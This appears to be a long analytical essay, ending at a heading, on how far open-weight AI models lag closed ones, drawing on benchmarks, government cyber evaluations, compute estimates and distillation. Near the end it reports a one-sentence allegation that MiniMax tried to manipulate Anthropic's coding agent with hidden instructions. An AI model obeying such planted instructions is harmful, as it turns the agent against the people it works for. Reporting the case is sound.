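Large developers may therefore be better at finding scale-dependent methods as well as using them. Josephson (2025) argues this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, based on the Sanderson study, which he co-wrote. Tom Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer groups could do frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects but more than most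 independent researchers can get.

This is a serious obstacle for a university, but a much smaller one for the companies behind the strongest open-weight models. Z.ai disclosed $216 million for a year of research compute, which would rent about 12,000 H100s for that year at $2 per chip-hour. Z.ai could do many experiments of the size Josephson describes, though a closed developer with a budget 20 times as large could try more ideas. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the bigger budget also helps with compute-independent methods, because the company can search through more of them and automate the search.

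Once someone publishes a method, other developers don't have to pay to discover it and only need training runs large enough to benefit. The curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* give a rough idea of how large. A developer with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations gets the full 3,360-fold gain from the decade's methods. With a tenth as much compute, the gain is still roughly 1,400-fold, but with 10<sup>16</sup> operations it is only about 20-fold. On these figures, scale dependence leaves small groups far behind but reduces a well-funded open developer's gain by a factor of only about 2.4.

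Even with that factor, the gap in loss can narrow. On the same curves, a leader with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and a follower with a tenth as many would be 0.22 apart in loss if both trained LSTMs and 0.18 apart if both trained modern transformers. The ratio of their losses above the floor matters most for long tasks, and it moves in the leader's favor. The follower's loss above the floor is 17% higher than the leader's with LSTMs and 24% higher with transformers.

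### What scale dependence means for limits on compute

Some proposals for slowing AI would cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The draft would also restrict research on training methods, because it assumes that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match one that used 243 times as many operations today. At Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate for small models, it would match one that used only about 10 times as many. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would work better than its supporters expect, and there would be less need to restrict research.

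The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while holding back research on methods, looks less promising because larger runs make it easier to notice methods whose gains grow with scale. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With training runs as large as today's, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that someone would be bound to notice.

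Sanderson and colleagues expect export controls, which limit compute indirectly, to slow the discovery and use of the largest improvements but not to stop smaller ones that work at any scale. Once a method is published, a restricted developer also no longer needs to run the experiments that led to it and only has to put it to use.

Forethought warns against using past rates to forecast progress in a world with capped compute. Many methods that are worthwhile at the scale of today's largest runs may still be undiscovered, in which case progress could continue for years under a cap. The evidence is also almost entirely about pretraining, although reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model that almost never solves a task produces few successes to reward, but nobody has measured how its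 efficiency gains change with compute.

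## Measuring how far open models lag

Estimates of efficiency gains suggest how quickly followers could catch up, while the lag between open and closed models shows how quickly they have done so. The lag on a given date is the time since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model available on that date. Calculating it takes only test scores and release dates, and repeating the calculation for many dates gives an average.

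On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score for comparing models of different ages. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

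When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model came out. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore understates its average over all days. If a new open leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind, the average lag would be 109 days. The lag also depends on which open models count. For models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, the lag is up to a year.

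### Epoch AI's average

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the scores have margins of error, its October 2025 analysis counted an open model as matching a closed one if their scores were not significantly different. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3). By this measure, the gap closed completely at one point, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

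Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index for each sample. It counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

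The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). But the margins of error around Kimi's and Gemini's scores overlap, so Kimi may count as level with Gemini or even with a later model.

Without that allowance, the average gap in ability over the same months was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to the lag estimated under the stricter rule than to the headline estimate of four months.

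### Longer lags on other tests

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot download. For most tests, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points. They measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing each threshold, which gave about 110 usable gaps. They had to judge which gaps to accept, because few tests include every important model.

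The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026. CAISI estimates each model's ability much as the ECI does, but from individual tasks instead of whole-benchmark scores. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

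The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model's lag at four months on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to combine many steps into one attack. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but the lag would be expected to grow with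 task length if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

The next version, GLM-5.3, also trailed the best closed models, by six to seven months on a version of the ECI for hacking skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build a complete working attack on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview. An open model may pass such a threshold well before it matches the closed model's success rate. The previous version, GLM-5.2, scored 21% of the possible points on CAISI's test of exploit building, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

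In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar lag on a very different kind of test, which involved reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

### Errors that make the lag look short

CAISI's results show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the percentage scores of GPT-5.5 and the two open models. DeepSeek's score on the hacking test is estimated from only part of the test.

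| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79 | 46 | – |
| PortBench (translating software into another programming language) | No | 78 | 44 | 42 |

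A saturated test, on which the best models get nearly everything right, hides the leader's advantage. All three models score at least 97% in mathematics, so the test would show almost no gap even if GPT-5.5 were far better at mathematics than the other two. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher there than Claude Opus 4.8, although Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 19 percentage points on PortBench.

Developers can also tune their models to public tests, for example by building practice tasks that closely resemble the test questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing any results, put the lag at eight months. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

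Tuning does not explain every difference between public and private tests. The hacking challenges are public and still show a wide gap, so the gap also depends on the subject. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers CAISI controlled, used the recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, so bad hosting probably does not explain the model's eight-month lag. Another possible source of exaggeration is that some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which could raise closed models' scores.

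Measuring the lag by release dates introduces an error that better tests cannot fix, because developers may finish training a model months before releasing it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to Ergo's lag of 175 days at release would give about nine and a half months. That overstates the difference between the two companies, because Amazon must also have spent some time preparing Ergo. But all the time between the closed model's training and its release should be included when measuring how long a dangerous ability has existed before anyone can download it.

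Missing scores can instead make the lag look too long. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI warned that it did not yet have enough results to rate several new open models, which were probably better than the DeepSeek model it used to represent open models. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not optimise its set-up for them.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

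Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, argue that open models catch up in half the time with each new era of language models. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They use different tests for each, because models saturate the old ones. They then measure how long open developers took to match the era's first closed model. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the first closed model of the agent era, after 4.8 months. If the lag halved each time, it would have been about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 3.1 405B passed in July 2024.

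This trend depends on which closed models the lag is measured from. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than three weeks after Opus 4.5. It scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts considered it the first reliable agent. That is a reasonable way to date an era, but it gives open models a lower score to beat. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The lags behind GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.2 are about 7, 8.5 and 6 months, so with these reference models the lag no longer halves.

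The 17-benchmark comparison reached almost the opposite conclusion. It found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released the original R1, and has grown since on both public and private tests. The two analyses disagree about R1. In the 17-benchmark comparison, R1 passed several thresholds that o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier, so the comparison recorded several short gaps at once. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 was still 12.1 points behind, so they counted the lag as lasting until May.

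*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a harder test, WeirdML, in which models solve unusual machine-learning tasks by writing code. Eleven months after o1-preview appeared, no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 models on these tasks. The time open models needed to match the first reasoning models was therefore 4.3, 8.5 or more than 11 months, depending on the test.

The 17-benchmark comparison also counts old thresholds that an open model passes late. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 added a gap of about ten months when it reached one such threshold, although it was not ten months behind overall. Counting these gaps makes sense for measuring how long closed developers' leads have lasted, but a few of them can lengthen the average even if the newest open models are close behind.

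AISI's hacking results are better suited to showing a trend, because AISI chose its 70 tasks to allow comparison with older models. Open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and those tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind, which is evidence that the gap narrowed in hacking. AISI cautioned that the newer open models had not yet had to match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

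The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag, from 3.5 months to four, is not evidence that the lag is growing. The earlier estimate's confidence interval includes four months, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

*The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports a trend more favourable to open models. Using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can finish, Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR itself estimates that task length at the frontier has recently doubled about every three and a half months, which is faster than Mozilla's rate for open models, and at that pace the gap would grow.

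Extrapolating from a few releases is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the shrinking gap on another index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### Converting months into effective compute

Turning a lag into a gap in effective compute requires a growth rate. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with a factor of five from additional compute and three from better methods. An open model that matches the leader of m months ago then trails today's leader by a factor of

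15<sup>m/12</sup>.

For four months this is 15<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 2.5. The table also shows a faster case, in which methods improve fivefold and effective compute grows 25-fold each year.

| Lag | Gap at 15-fold yearly growth | Gap at 25-fold yearly growth | Measurements near this lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0× | 2.2× | Raschka on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 4 months | 2.5× | 2.9× | Epoch AI, early 2026; AISI, narrow hacking tasks |
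| 6 months | 3.9× | 5.0× | Raschka on Ergo; CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
| 7 months | 4.9× | 6.5× | Epoch AI, furniture assembly; Barry, hacking |
| 8 months | 6.1× | 8.5× | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 10 months | 9.6× | 14.6× | Upper end for private benchmarks |

A lag of four months therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.5-fold in effective compute, and a lag of ten months to a gap of about tenfold. Someone who used only public tests could conclude that an open developer needs about 2.5 times as much effective compute to catch up, when it actually needs about ten times as much.

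The conversion also shows that the leader's advantage can grow even as the lag shortens. A six-month lag at 15-fold yearly growth is a 3.9-fold gap, while a five-month lag at 30-fold growth is a 4.1-fold gap. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, where he puts Kimi K3 about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but adds that "the months are denser now."

ECI scores support this. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Stewart reports that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rise of about 2.2 points a month. That is almost twice the earlier rate, so a four-month lag is now a gap of about 9 points, up from about 5.

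The gap in actual training operations can be very different. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. CAISI found the two models about equally capable, so DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute. If everyone's training methods became three times as efficient each year, that would account for a factor of about 2.2. The remaining factor of three could come from an error in the GPT-5 estimate or from advantages that only followers have.

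## How methods and abilities reach open developers

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, and progress shared by the whole field explains only part of that saving. Some of the rest may have come from the leaders. A follower can read their papers, work out how they got a result, hire their staff or train on their models' outputs. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho concludes that all this probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

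Followers narrow the gap only through things that help them more than they help the leader. Ho thinks papers, imitation and hiring give followers little relative advantage. He expects distillation to cut the compute followers need severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

### Published papers

Every developer can read a paper on the day it appears, but using its methods takes longer because a company usually can't change the design of a model already in training. Ho's example allows three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

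Published papers help leaders at least as much as followers. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, including multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the intermediate results a model stores for earlier tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic can read those papers and have more compute to apply the methods, and they publish far less themselves. Ho also points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, so he sees no reason to expect poorer companies to out-invent richer ones. He allows that a company short of compute may try risky ideas that a leader would hesitate to test in a much more expensive run.

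Publication matters more among the open developers themselves. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes Chinese companies deliberately sharing ideas and building on one another's work, which lets good methods quickly become standard. Companies with small research budgets can then avoid each paying for the same failed experiments.

### Copying a result without the recipe

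Just knowing that something can be done helps a follower. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, in that one company's breakthrough leads others to put serious effort into a problem they might otherwise have left alone.

One example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built an imitation, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, although DeepMind had described only the broad design, not the exact architecture or training method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. By Ho's rough estimate, it took 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train, half as many as AlphaFold 2. Nobody knows how much more compute RoseTTAFold would have needed to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy, so this doesn't show that it was more efficient.

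Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and several companies had their own versions within months. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which would make the quickest imitator another rich company.

Imitation also takes a lot of trial and error. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, whereas they would need few experiments if they could copy finished recipes. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. He admits that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but the effect looks far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

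### Staff who change employers

A researcher who changes jobs can tell a new employer which ideas worked and which ones wasted months. Some researchers have moved from leading developers to open ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. But people also move the other way, and the leaders pay more. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

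Staff can also share technical secrets without changing jobs. According to Lambert, people in Silicon Valley accept that staff chat with friends at other companies about the latest secrets of their models. This mostly helps the leading companies around San Francisco, since developers in Beijing or Paris have fewer friends at those companies.

### What DeepSeek spent on V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for everything after that. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

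Many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs. Ege Erdil checked the figures in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and found them plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

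The chips had to run at only about 23% of their peak speed to do that in the reported time. Erdil thought the run, if anything, looked expensive for a model of this design.

The headline figure is accurate, but it excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and trial runs. The $10,000 for 5,000 hours of later training can hardly include the cost of the separate reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, mentions an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They would have cost about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the headline figure. DeepSeek could use those chips for years and for many models, so only part of that cost would belong to V3. But a rival that had to do all the research from scratch would need a budget closer to $1 billion than to the headline figure.

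DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1. Erdil estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, but he had to guess how many answers the model produced in each training step. His guess implies about 520 million answers in total. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps in the main experiment, or about 5.3 million. The reinforcement learning therefore probably cost much less than he estimated, and nearly all of R1's compute probably went into pretraining.

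Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in all. It guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o. If methods improve three- to fivefold a year, that delay explains a factor of 1.9 to 2.6, which leaves a factor of four or five unexplained. Erdil judged that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American companies. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek needing so much less compute, so the guess for o1 may well be too high.

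DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after o1-preview came out. Lockwood, in *DeepSeek R1*, counts only one month from the release of the o1 version that DeepSeek used for comparison. The day after R1's release, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it a true replication of o1. o1 scored higher than R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. DeepSeek could move this fast because it already had a strong base model. Erdil estimates that the main stage of reinforcement learning might have taken only seven or eight days.

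R1 was also much cheaper to use, at $2.20 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1. Erdil attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### Amodei's reply and the models that followed

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after DeepSeek released R1. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek had done nothing out of the ordinary. He ran a competitor and was also calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but readers can check his reasoning.

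Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Dario Amodei's essay. He guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He considered DeepSeek-V3 weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost as low as an eighth of Sonnet's would have been on trend. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Even a slower gain of threefold a year would imply about a fifth or a sixth, so V3 looks consistent with the trend, though it was the first such model from a Chinese company.

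Amodei expected richer companies to adopt whatever DeepSeek had discovered and keep spending billions, but on better models. The leading companies' compute budgets have since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Amodei's other prediction has held up less well. In January 2025, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and thought it would end quickly as the leaders began spending hundreds of millions. But open developers have kept releasing reasoning models within months of the leaders. In mid-2026, Interconnects called it surprising that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their developers had.

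DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3. Epoch AI estimates that the Pro version took only about three times as much compute to train as V3. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek says the model is three to six months behind the best closed ones. ChinaTalk suspects in *DeepSeek V4* that the lag is longer.

V4 also shows how much a chip shortage can limit an efficient developer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked chips to run it. American officials say DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report.

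Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The German broadcaster DW reported that it rivaled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power and at a fraction of the cost. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that 98% of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1% or 2%. In hacking, however, British and American government testers found K3 well behind the newest closed models. K3 came out less than two months after Fable 5, too soon for Moonshot to have pretrained a large model in response, so Moonshot could only have learned from Fable 5 in the later stages of training.

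### How distillation works and what it saves

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. If a text begins "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give Canberra a 95% chance and Sydney 3%, which is more informative than the word "Canberra" alone. A closed developer's customers usually see only the finished text, so rivals train their models on that instead, and people now call both methods distillation.

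DeepSeek tested how well reasoning transfers by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples from R1. The table gives the percentage scores that Epoch AI collected.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
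| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

How close the smallest student comes to R1 depends heavily on the test. It gets 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 36% of R1's score on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. MATH results alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability distillation can transfer to a model small enough for a phone.

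Ho says the student models learned from R1's full probabilities, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) says they were trained in the ordinary way on examples R1 had written. If so, an outsider could do the same with any model whose reasoning is visible. OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers, and Erdil suggests that R1's success with so few examples explains why a company would want to hide its model's reasoning.

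DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion it used to pretrain V3. Buying 4 billion tokens at o1's price of $60 per million would cost $240,000. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which would cost less than $2,000 on rented H100s. But the student must already be a capable model, and somebody has to pay for its pretraining.

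How much pretraining a follower can skip is much less certain. Ho finds that the R1 students needed several times less pretraining judging by GPQA, and several orders of magnitude less judging by MATH. He distrusts both results because they differ so much, so he looks for students that keep about 95% of the teacher's performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

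One of these examples saves tokens and the other saves parameters. Neither saving converts neatly into compute, and "several-fold" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

Leaders can also limit distillation by restricting access to their best models. Most rivals had no Mythos outputs to train on while Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners.

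### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A student that only imitates its teacher gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which an agent has to do constantly over a long task. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program checks each one. Each answer then gets an advantage,

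A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than any other and the model learns nothing from the question.

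DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on V3's base model without showing it any worked examples, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method works badly on weak models because they rarely get hard questions right. Distillation helps these models most, because imitating a teacher model can get them to sometimes succeed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that small models distilled from R1 did better than small models that got the same reinforcement learning directly.

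Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less relevant for the strongest models, because later training now depends more on a model's own experience than on having the smartest teacher. A follower therefore has to build large numbers of practice tasks, write programs that check the results, and pay for millions of attempts. According to Kili Technology, a training-data company, DeepSeek combined both methods for V4 by training specialist models for different subjects and then distilling ten teachers, all its own models, into one.

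### The accusations against Chinese developers

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

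The agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bypassed regional blocks through gray-market resellers called "transfer stations", shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when one stopped working. The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) adds that MiniMax allegedly tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding agent with hidden instructions.

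Distilling R1's reasoning into Qwen used 4 billion tokens, which suggests that billions of tokens would be enough to matter. MiniMax may have collected far more. Anthropic's accusation implies at least 10 million exchanges, which would total at least 100 billion tokens at Lambert's suggested figure of 10,000 tokens each.

Some details of the agencies' case are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports DeepSeek's denial that R1's success depended on training on rivals' output.

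The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But even 10 billion tokens at o1's price would have added only $600,000, about a tenth of that figure. The research and trial runs that DeepSeek openly excluded almost certainly cost much more.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Much of the training on American models' output happened openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of compute because an American model answers a hard question once and a Chinese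 team can reuse the answer many times.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

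The public evidence fits the second view better. Pretraining took 96% of V3's chip-hours, and DeepSeek's documented savings there came from the model's design and careful engineering. Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of V3's training text. Such data can have a large effect late in training, so distillation may well explain why Chinese models score close to the leaders on reasoning and coding tests, but not how their developers got strong base models so cheaply.

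American companies are trying to make distillation harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their defenses through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which describes the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's open models. The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Interconnects, changing the rules on distillation is unlikely to determine how far open models lag.

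### Testing the verdict on a tenfold gap

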